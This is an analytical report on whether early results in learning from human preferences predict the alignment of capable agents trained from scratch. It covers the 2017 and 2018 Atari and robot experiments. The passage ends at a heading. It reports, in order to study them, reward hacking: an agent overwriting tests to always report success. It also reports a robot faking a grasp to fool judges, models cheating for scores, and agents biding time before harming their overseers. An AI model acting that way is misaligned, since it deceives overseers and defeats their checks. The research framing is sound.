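# Do Early Successes in Learning from Human Preferences Predict the Alignment of Capable Agents Trained Without Human Data?

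## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training an artificial agent when nobody can write down a score for the behavior they want. People watch pairs of short recordings of the agent and choose the one they prefer. A neural network learns to predict those choices, and the agent then trains using the network's predictions as its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the method to modern neural networks and tested it on Atari video games and simulated robots. Developers later applied the same idea to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became one of the techniques used to train ChatGPT.

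Some of the 2017 agents had no human examples to copy. They began by acting at random, and comparisons alone were enough to teach them most of their tasks. That record invites an inference about much more capable machines:

1. People trained agents that started from random behavior, using nothing but comparisons between recordings.
2. The agents came to do what the people asked.
3. The recipe contains nothing peculiar to games or toy robots. It needs an agent that produces behavior and a person who can tell better behavior from worse.
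4. The same recipe should therefore make a far more capable agent do what people want.

Most of the dispute concerns step 3, though the words "do what the people asked" in step 2 also raise a difficulty. Christiano and colleagues made a weaker claim than step 4. They wrote that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment, and they presented their experiments as progress towards doing so.

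### Reinforcement learning and learned rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that depends on what happened. The part of the agent that chooses its actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones.

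Somebody has to supply the reward. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. For a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, the programmer would have to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behavior that maximizes the formula without satisfying the programmer. Researchers call this reward hacking. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, gives a programming example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A developer rewards an agent for code that passes a set of automatic tests, and the agent can earn the reward by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

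People can sometimes avoid writing a formula by demonstrating the task for the agent to imitate. This fails when no person can perform the behavior, as with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike ours. A person who could never steer such a robot may still recognize when it moves well, which is all that comparisons require.

The network that learns from the comparisons is the reward model. Suppose a judge sees two clips, A and B, each a short stretch of the agent's behavior. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every step of each clip. Write R_A for the total over clip A and R_B for the total over clip B. The model's forecast of the judge's choice is then

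P(judge prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Equal totals give a forecast of 50%. A lead of one point for A gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. Training the reward model adjusts the predicted rewards until the forecasts fit the judges' answers as closely as possible. Preference learning consists of fitting the reward model to comparisons and training a policy to score well on it.

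The formula models the judge's choices and has no separate term for what the judge should have chosen. If judges consistently prefer the worse of two clips because it looks better, a well-fitted reward model will give the agent more reward for looking better.

### Two training routes

Preference learning can start from two very different policies, and much of the argument turns on which one a given success involved.

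Developers train a language model on human preferences only after training it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of human text. The model then writes by drawing on its own predictions. Byrnes stresses that this is peculiar, because the observation that a person wrote the letter "a" in some context turns directly into the behavior of writing "a" in that context, with no reward involved. The resulting policy already explains, argues and apologizes more or less as people do. The human prior, or imitation prior, is this tendency to act as people do, acquired by imitation before any reinforcement learning.

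Only afterwards do developers collect comparisons of the model's answers, fit a reward model and train the policy against it. While doing so they commonly subtract a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each answer the policy earns

reward model's prediction − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the probability that the policy in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability under the pretrained model it started from, and β is a constant that the developers choose. An answer that training has made a thousand times likelier costs about 6.9β. The policy can change its habits where the reward model pays enough for the change, but outputs that the pretrained model would almost never have written stay expensive, even when the reward model badly overrates them.

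An agent trained from scratch has neither protection. Its network starts with random weights, so its first actions are noise, and any later structure in its behavior comes from the environment and the reward. A KL penalty towards the starting policy would be pointless, because that policy contains no human behavior to preserve and staying close to it would keep the agent useless. The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots does keep each update inside a "trust region" around the previous policy, but this limits only the size of each step, not how far the policy moves over a whole training run.

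Byrnes considers this difference decisive. He takes the apparent kindness of current language models as some evidence of real kindness, with caveats, because they inherit their behavior from human text. He would take the same behavior as almost no evidence in an agent trained from scratch, because such an agent could learn a lot about people by watching them, including what they want, without acquiring any tendency to act as they do.

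### Current projects to build agents without human data

The best-funded attempt at the second route is Ineffable Intelligence, the London company David Silver founded after leaving Google DeepMind. He led reinforcement learning there and played a central part in its game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero. In April 2025, before he left, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which forecasts agents that become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

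Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Its backers include the state-owned British Business Bank and the British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI, which offers the companies it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA is designing infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning with the company. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to run its training, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September, Silver had recruited six senior colleagues with the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026). Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's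 StarCraft II player, and one of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning.

It is not certain how strictly Ineffable will do without human data. Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, put it most plainly in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*: "No pre-training. No imitation." But investors have reason to make the break with current practice sound clean. Sovereign AI describes agents that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data", which could also mean agents that start from such data and then leave it behind. Silver's earlier systems include both kinds. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

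Sutton cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the lab aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data as a substitute for experience because, they argue, the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

The 2017 inference matters in practice for these plans because the steering method that Silver and Sutton sketched is closely related to preference learning: users correct a learned reward function through feedback. Few people are checking whether the inference would hold. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of AI safety and alignment researchers concentrate on language models.

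Evidence from language models has not settled the question either. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures that Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, gave in 2026. In his introduction, Rob Wiblin summarizes Christiano's view that, on recent evidence, present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes leads to cleverer cheating. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". These models were first trained to imitate human text. If he is right, starting from a human prior does not guarantee good conduct after training, and the lack of such a prior cannot be the only reason preference learning fails.

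### What "aligned" means, and why a high score is a weaker finding

In this report, an agent is aligned if it tries to do what its overseers intend, even when nobody observes it. "Tries" refers to how the policy selects actions. An aligned agent selects the actions it predicts will bring about what the overseers had in mind, including in situations that never arose in training. It may still fail because it lacks skill. A misaligned agent may perform well as long as doing so serves some other goal.

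Byrnes treats the problem as an engineering one, asking what source code and training environments will produce an agent that is trying to do X, where X is what the developer wants it to be trying to do. He concedes that there are hard borderline cases, such as when the overseers' wishes contradict each other. His argument relies only on clear cases, such as an agent that cooperates while waiting for a good opportunity to kill its programmers.

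Christiano and colleagues measured something more modest, in two ways. Where a task had a known score, they hid it from the agent and checked how much of it the agent earned. Where a task had no score, they stated a goal in ordinary language and asked a person how well the agent's behavior fulfilled it. Both are sensible tests of whether comparisons can convey a task, but they measure behavior only in the kind of setting where the agent trained, and the same behavior there can come from different aims. For example, a driving agent that has learned to keep pace with traffic may be matching the traffic in general or only the car directly ahead, and no one can tell which from a recording until that car turns off the road. If the agent then follows the car into a field, this is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward in training was correct but the agent pursues an unintended goal once the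 situation changes.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the 2017 agents' interactions with the environment, so in one sense the agents behaved well unobserved. But the agents playing Atari saw only the game screen, and nothing on it showed which moments people would later judge. Their good behavior in the rest is therefore no evidence about how an agent would behave if it could work out when people were looking.

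### Three differences and three readings

The early results involved weak agents, short horizons, and goals that people could check by eye, so they may not extend to capable agents trained without human data.

A horizon is the period over which an agent's actions are planned, rewarded or judged. In the 2017 work, human judges compared clips of one to two seconds, which is long enough to see whether a simulated robot is moving forward, but a research program or an investment strategy can look sound for months before it fails. The reward model also predicts a reward for each step and adds these up, which works best when good behavior is visible in individual steps.

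The 2017 judges were contractors without special expertise, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then judged by what they saw. This is enough to evaluate a backflip, but it would not be enough to evaluate the security of a large computer program. There, a judge may simply favor the more convincing of two answers, and the reward model will then learn to reward being convincing.

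Errors were easy to correct because the agents were weak. When an agent in a game did something unwanted, its developers could stop it, change the reward and retrain it, and the agent could not hide the fault or prevent the change. Byrnes expects this cycle to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers' intervention as another obstacle.

There are three competing interpretations of the early successes. One is that the method works but is limited by human judgment. On this view, human comparisons conveyed the goal wherever people could tell good behavior from bad, so the remaining task is scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

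Others, including Byrnes, think the lack of a human prior limits what preference learning can do. In their view, comparisons can adjust a policy that already acts roughly as people do, but a capable agent trained from scratch would learn to earn approval and would abandon the approved behavior when something else brought more reward.

The results may also be too small to settle the question. Agents that could neither deceive a judge nor plan beyond their game would have behaved much the same whether the method instills the intended aims or merely produces high scores.

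Experiments can partly distinguish these readings. If human judgment is the limit, failures should shrink when a program uses the true score to answer the comparisons in place of people (synthetic labels). If the missing prior is the cause, failures should persist even with perfect answers and shrink when the agent first imitates human demonstrations. If the early agents were just too weak, the outcome should change as tasks lengthen and agents improve. All of these tests have flaws. A program can answer comparisons correctly only where someone has already written down a score, which rules out most of the goals for which people want preference learning, and demonstrations make an agent more skillful as well as more human in its habits.

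## The 2017 experiments: agents trained from human comparisons alone

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, but only on small problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, names TAMER as one of the first systems to resemble the modern version. A person watched the TAMER agent live and rated what it did. Much harder tasks would have taken too much human time. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game, and some early systems learned only while somebody was giving them feedback.

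Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored all the play that nobody watched. They estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. Teaching an agent an Atari game took about five hours of human work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, and about $25 of computer time. At those prices, they thought there was already little to gain from asking people fewer questions.

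### How the training worked

The policy and the reward model learned side by side, in a loop:

1. The policy, a neural network with random weights, acts in the game or the robot simulator.
2. A program takes short clips from the recordings, 1.5 seconds long for robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari games, and puts them in pairs.
3. A person watches each pair and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The contractors took three to five seconds on average.
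4. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its forecasts fit the answers. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell".
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
6. The improved policy does new things, the program takes clips of those, and the person compares them.

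The first 500 comparisons in each Atari game, and the first quarter of the comparisons for each robot, showed agents acting at random. A judge could only say which of two flailing robots had drifted further to the right. But random behavior varies, and these small differences were enough for the agents to start learning.

The forecasts come from the formula given earlier, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 over clip A and to 1 over clip B, the forecast that the judge will prefer A is

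P(A preferred) = e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) = 0.88.

People also misclick and lose concentration, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the forecast to

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84.

In training, the reward model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's answer. The penalty is 0.17 if the judge picks A and 1.85 if the judge picks B. After a B, the next adjustment moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. The allowance for random answers also limits the effect of careless clicks. It caps every forecast at 95%, so the penalty for a single contrary answer is never more than about 3. Under the plain formula, the penalty for a contrary answer on a pair with a ten-point gap would be 10.

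The formula predicts which of two clips a person will prefer using only the difference between their total predicted rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step would not change any prediction, so the comparisons cannot determine which level of reward counts as zero. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

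"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tests a way to choose which pairs people compare. The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and used the average of their predictions as the reward. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

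The judges watched clips less than two seconds long, but the policy planned further ahead. In the Atari games it took 15 steps per second and discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a reward almost seven seconds away still counted 37% as much as an immediate one. The judges never had to evaluate a plan, and their instructions told them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. They marked good and bad moments, and the reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to reach more of the good ones.

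### Results on tasks with a known score

For each benchmark task, Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on the true score, on synthetic labels a program generated from that score, and on human comparisons.

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a simulated "Ant" run to the right. With 700 comparisons per task, preference learning nearly matched training on the true score on all eight, though training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better "shaped", meaning that it also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success. In the published conference version, they added that the cause might be the scale of the rewards or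 a setting that encourages varied actions.

The seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came near it on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but didn't catch up. Human judges supplied 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, their answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

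Two games departed from this pattern, in opposite directions. In Qbert, the player changes the color of blocks by hopping on them. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, although the same method came near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning when a program supplied correct synthetic labels. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that short clips of Qbert may be confusing to watch. If so, the agent failed because people could not judge the game well from 1.7 seconds of play.

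In Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons beat ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent has to overtake other cars to score, but a policy that starts at random hardly ever does, so it has almost no score to learn from. Synthetic labels do not help much, because two clips without points are labelled a tie. The human judges, however, rewarded any progress towards passing a car. Similarly, the instructions for the Ant asked judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and it learned better from their answers than from synthetic ones, even though the original reward also contained a bonus for staying upright.

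These agents had no demonstrations to copy, but they did receive some human knowledge through the choices of judges who knew what progress looks like. However, the judges could only choose among things the agent happened to do. An agent driving at random sometimes gains on another car, and a robot moving at random sometimes lurches in the right direction. A policy typing random characters would practically never produce two computer programs, one visibly closer to working than the other, so judges would have no basis for a preference. For tasks like that, an agent trained from scratch needs some other source of early progress.

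The evidence for the Qbert and Enduro results is also weak, because Christiano and colleagues made only one run per task with human labels, whereas they averaged their synthetic results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game. They had found that learned rewards make training more variable, so a second run with human labels might have gone differently. One contractor departed from the labeling schedule, and that was enough to make one robot's progress irregular. An author supplied the comparisons for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, tested common reward-learning algorithms on simple diagnostic tasks and found their performance highly sensitive to implementation details, which is another reason for caution about single runs.

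### The backflip and two other new behaviors

Benchmarks with a known score are useful for measurement, but nobody needs preference learning when a score exists. The experiments therefore also included three behaviors without a score, taught using the same settings as before. Each used a simulated body or game from the benchmarks, but with a different goal.

| Environment | Benchmark goal | New goal | Comparisons for the new goal |
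|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Move to the right | Do backflips, landing upright each time | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot | Run to the right as fast as possible | Move forward on one leg | 800 |
| Enduro | Pass as many cars as possible | Stay level with other cars | About 1,300 |

The backflip became the best-known result. A person spent less than an hour on the 900 comparisons, and the Hopper learned to flip, land on its foot and flip again. The policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post accompanying the paper. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand for the same trick. It rewarded backward rotation, and more so when the robot was higher off the ground. The robot trained with this formula also flipped, but they thought it looked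 much less elegant.

A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, so the judge gave the agent at most about 900 bits in all. The agent learned everything else it needed for flipping through 70 hours of trial and error under the simulator's physics. The judge only had to pick out one behavior among those the agent could discover.

The evidence for the new behaviors is less formal than for the benchmarks. The authors did the labeling themselves and judged the results by watching the agents. They reported some flaws. For example, the Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior. Still, a robot repeatedly flipping and landing is easy to recognize.

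### What happened when the comparisons stopped early

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes produced bizarre behavior. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events forever.

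A plausible explanation is that a beginner at Pong constantly misses the ball and almost never scores, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad and very little about winning one. The reward model can be accurate about all the play it was trained on and still provide no useful guidance once the agent can return every ball. In normal training, a judge would have seen new clips of the endless volleys and could have preferred a clip with a winning shot.

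The failure came from training a policy on a reward model that had learned from a different kind of behavior. Human error played no part, because all the comparisons in this test came from the program that knew the true score. The agent was also not capable of deceiving anyone.

Early comparisons are an especially poor guide to skilled behavior when an agent starts at random, because its first actions are noise and resemble nothing it will do later. The 2017 agents had no pretrained policy to stay close to, so they depended on people continuing to watch them. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concludes that human feedback generally has to continue throughout learning. This is easy in Pong, where an agent that prolongs volleys instead of scoring is easy to spot and does no harm while someone corrects it.

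The researchers also tested different forms of question. With single frames instead of clips of the robots, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame, and they chose the shortest length at which judges no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. For the robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from numerical scores for each clip. In Atari, neither was consistently better.

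### How the authors prepared the tasks

Standard versions of these tasks contain clues to the goal besides the score. Many end an episode when the agent fails, such as when a robot falls over or the player runs out of lives. If every step carries a small positive reward, the agent will learn to survive because surviving means more steps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so a reward model could have accidentally taught the agent to survive or to end episodes early.

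Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about through the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that an episode had ended. They also blacked out the on-screen score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to read the numbers. These precautions make the results more convincing because they rule out several ways of succeeding without learning from the judges.

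Another change made the tasks easier for preference learning. The original robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because a judge cannot see torque in a video. That was reasonable for testing whether comparisons can convey a visible goal. But the owner of a real robot does care about strain on the motors, and without the penalty, the experiments did not test how preference learning handles effects that matter but that a judge cannot see.

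The judges also got more guidance than "choose the better clip." Atari contractors had to play the game for five minutes first. The robot instructions defined the center of each body and explained how to break ties. For Reacher, a robot arm that follows a target, they said that being near the target for a while and then far away is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. People are unlikely to arrive at that rule by intuition. The researchers already knew the reward function for these benchmarks and had translated it into instructions, so the contractors' comparisons conveyed a goal that had already been worked out.

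Those goals were also simple. The true rewards in the robot tasks were at most quadratic functions of positions, distances and velocities, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" acknowledges that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for these tasks. The experiments used neural networks so that the method would also work for goals like the backflip.

### How much the environments contributed

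A video game may push an agent towards good play even without episode endings and visible scores. Burda and colleagues tested this by training agents with no information about the goal, withholding both the game score and the end-of-episode signal. The agents earned reward only for "curiosity". A network predicted what the agent would observe after each action, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. As the network improved, familiar situations earned the agent less reward, which drove it towards situations the network could not yet predict. The researchers used the game score only afterwards, to measure how well the agent played.

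The experiments covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The curious agents scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network represented the screen. In some games they scored comparably to agents trained on the score. One agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., and a simulated Ant developed something like walking.

Breakout shows how this can happen. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each brick earns points. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has seen many times. Because dying leads back to something so familiar, the agent learns to avoid it without any signal that it has died. The games in the 2017 experiments restarted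 in the same way.

Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players through a game by constantly offering them something new, so seeking novelty often earns points. But in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

A respectable score in an Atari game like Breakout does not by itself show that an agent learned the goal from its judges, since an agent with no judges can also get one. This is a particular problem for the broader argument about capable agents, because most of the world, unlike these games, was not designed so that exploring it leads to progress towards what people want.

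The comparisons still appear to have contributed to the agents' performance. Christiano and colleagues measured their agents against reinforcement learning on the true score, a higher bar than random play. Their agents also received no curiosity reward, so the design of the game could help only indirectly. In Breakout, an agent trained on synthetic labels scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels, and a helpful environment alone would not explain why more labels led to better play. Christiano and colleagues did not test an agent trained on randomly chosen answers, which would have shown directly how much of the score came from the game.

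In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) later ran a comparable check on agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. When they replaced the true rewards in standard benchmarks with zeros or a constant, the agents did as well or better in many of them. The quality of the recordings mattered far more than the reward. They also cite Freire and colleagues, who point out that hiding the reward in an ordinary benchmark is too easy a test, because a reward of +1 or −1 everywhere is often sufficient. Shin, Dragan and Brown's finding does not carry over directly to the 2017 agents, which gathered their own experience and had no episode endings to exploit, but it does show that a good score can be weak evidence of a good reward model.

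The better test is whether an agent can learn a behavior that neither the environment nor the data favors. Shin and colleagues ran such a test using recordings of a simulated robot traveling between random points in a maze. The robot learned from a small number of comparisons to circle the maze counterclockwise indefinitely, although no recorded clip contained a full circuit.

The backflip is the same kind of evidence, and it is the strongest reply to the curiosity results. Nothing in the Hopper's simulator favors flipping backwards and landing upright over other movements. A curious Hopper might well jump and tumble, since falls are hard to predict, but it would have no reason to settle on one trick and repeat it. Enduro is an even clearer case, because in the same game the agent learned to overtake cars or stay level with them depending on which the judges preferred. The game's design cannot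 explain both behaviors. The walking Ants also fit this pattern, since curiosity taught Burda and colleagues' Ant to walk but left it free to wander in any direction, whereas the judged Ant learned to go right.

Human comparisons steered these agents, even though the agents had no human behavior to build on. The people comparing clips always selected for behavior they could check in under two seconds of video.

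### What the authors claimed, and Christiano's later account

Christiano and colleagues mainly claimed to have the first evidence that preference learning could extend economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning, which they called a step towards practical use. They did not claim that their agents had acquired the aims of their judges. In the long run, they wanted learning from preferences to be no harder than learning from a programmed reward, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values instead of simple goals.

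In its blog post, OpenAI acknowledged the method's main weakness, that the algorithm can do no better than the judge's sense of which behavior looks right. It mentioned a robot hand that had fooled its judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

While Christiano was still at OpenAI, he said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* that the goal for a weak AI is easy to state, because you want it to do something that looks good to you. With a very strong AI, he thought, even saying what the right behavior is becomes philosophically difficult. The backflip is entirely an example of the easy case. A flip that looks good to the judge is a good flip, so the experiment could not reveal any difference between pleasing the judge and doing what the judge wanted.

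Christiano explained the project's purpose most fully in a later defense of it, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that would arise if it worked. He wanted to get the basic method running so that people would study those problems and work on fixes. At first he considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have been enough to show that the method could work with a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human judges would be more convincing.

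On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the method very simple and said that others would probably have developed it anyway and that he had mostly sped up its development. He saw it as a step in a progression and was unsure whether it would be the last.

In the 2023 essay, Christiano lists two difficulties with the method that he already saw in 2015. The consequences of an AI's actions are hard to evaluate, and an AI might behave well until it could do serious harm, then do it too quickly for anyone to detect or correct. He thought these difficulties might make simple versions of the method "totally unworkable", though he was very unsure whether that would happen before or after AI had transformed society. The 2017 experiments answered the objection about cost, but they could not test either difficulty, because the human judges could see the consequences of the agents' actions within seconds and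 none of the agents was capable of waiting for a chance to do serious harm.

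## The 2018 experiments: what human demonstrations and continuing feedback added

Preference learning from a random start stalls when random play contains no behavior worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games, with and without first having them imitate recordings of a person playing. The team came from DeepMind and OpenAI and included three of the 2017 authors. This is the closest the early work came to a direct test of what a human prior adds to preference learning.

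The prior was small. It came from one expert game tester, who supplied 12 to 84 minutes of play per game, whereas a language model is trained to imitate a large share of everything people have written.

### How the demonstrations entered the training

Six of the games came from the 2017 experiments. In the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), an agent that explores at random hardly ever scores.

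The policy was a network that estimates, for each of 18 possible actions, how much reward will follow if the agent takes it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With demonstrations, training ran as follows:

1. The network imitates the expert. On each recorded screen, training pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for all other actions by a fixed margin.
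2. The resulting policy plays the game, and a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
3. The reward model learns from those comparisons, and the policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards attached.
4. The policy then plays 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After each round, the judge compares some new clips and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

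The imitation term stayed in the objective throughout training, so the agent was trained towards the expert's actions from start to finish. The term resembles the KL penalty used for language models, which applies to everything the policy produces, but it directly affected only the agent's choices on screens that appeared in the recordings.

A full run used 6,800 comparisons and 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play. The shortest schedule used about 1,100 comparisons. Most runs used synthetic labels, and Ibarz and colleagues repeated each of those experiments three times. Human contractors judged clips only for agents that also had demonstrations, so no agent in the 2018 results learned from human judgments alone.

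### Where demonstrations decided the outcome

The table gives average scores with 6,800 synthetic labels. The agents with demonstrations also received automatic labels, explained below. The last column shows agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on the true score.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Comparisons and demonstrations | True score and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
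| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more comparisons | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

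In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, preference learning achieved nothing without demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough to improve performance significantly.

Demonstrations made no significant difference in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, and may have hurt performance in Seaquest. They clearly hurt it in Enduro, where the expert who gave the demonstrations played poorly and scored lower than every trained agent. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the imitation term during training, the Enduro agent improved, but agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse.

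Enduro also shows that the learning algorithm can matter more than the prior. The 2017 algorithm scored zero there on synthetic labels. The 2018 agents without demonstrations also started at random, but they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and scored 1,600. In BeamRider, the newer algorithm scored about 3,000 points, compared with 10,000 for the older one. An agent that starts at random may therefore fail because it lacks a human prior or because it explores badly.

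Ibarz and colleagues also compared their agents with pure imitation, but their counts of the wins differ. In the abstract, they report that their agents beat imitation in seven of nine games, and in the discussion they add that about 1,000 comparisons were enough for those seven. In the results section, they report that preference learning with demonstrations beat imitation in eight games, all except Private Eye, and that in six games it did so in every condition. The exact count matters little, because imitation alone is known to do badly in most Atari games.

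### Help with exploration

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that a synthetic judge marks a large share of clip pairs as ties. An agent that has imitated an expert reaches parts of the game where some clips contain points and others don't, so the comparisons become more informative.

The demonstrations changed which situations the agent reached, which is different from giving it human motives. The reward model still determined which behavior training reinforced in those situations. The expert and the synthetic judge also both favored a high score, so the experiments could not show whether an agent that has imitated people will keep behaving as they do when its reward favors something else.

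The results on the Atari game Private Eye are a small hint that early successes will not predict the alignment of capable agents trained without human data. Preference learning damaged agents that had started out imitating the expert, and they ended up worse than agents that only imitated. A poor learned reward did this serious harm even though the imitation term was pulling the agents back towards the expert's play the whole time.

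The damage stopped when the researchers also used the demonstrations to teach the reward model. They paired each early clip of the agent's play with a random clip from the recordings and automatically marked the expert's clip as the better one. These labels helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout they hurt, because the reward model learned to favor the expert's way of playing. This expert never dug a tunnel through the bricks to bounce the ball around behind the wall, as good players do.

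The researchers accidentally blacked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's own view, and this alone reduced the agents' scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. This suggests that the imitation was shallow. The agents seem to have learned what to press on particular screens, which is much narrower than the general tendency to act as people do that Byrnes has in mind when he gives language models some credit for kindness.

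### What happened with a frozen reward model

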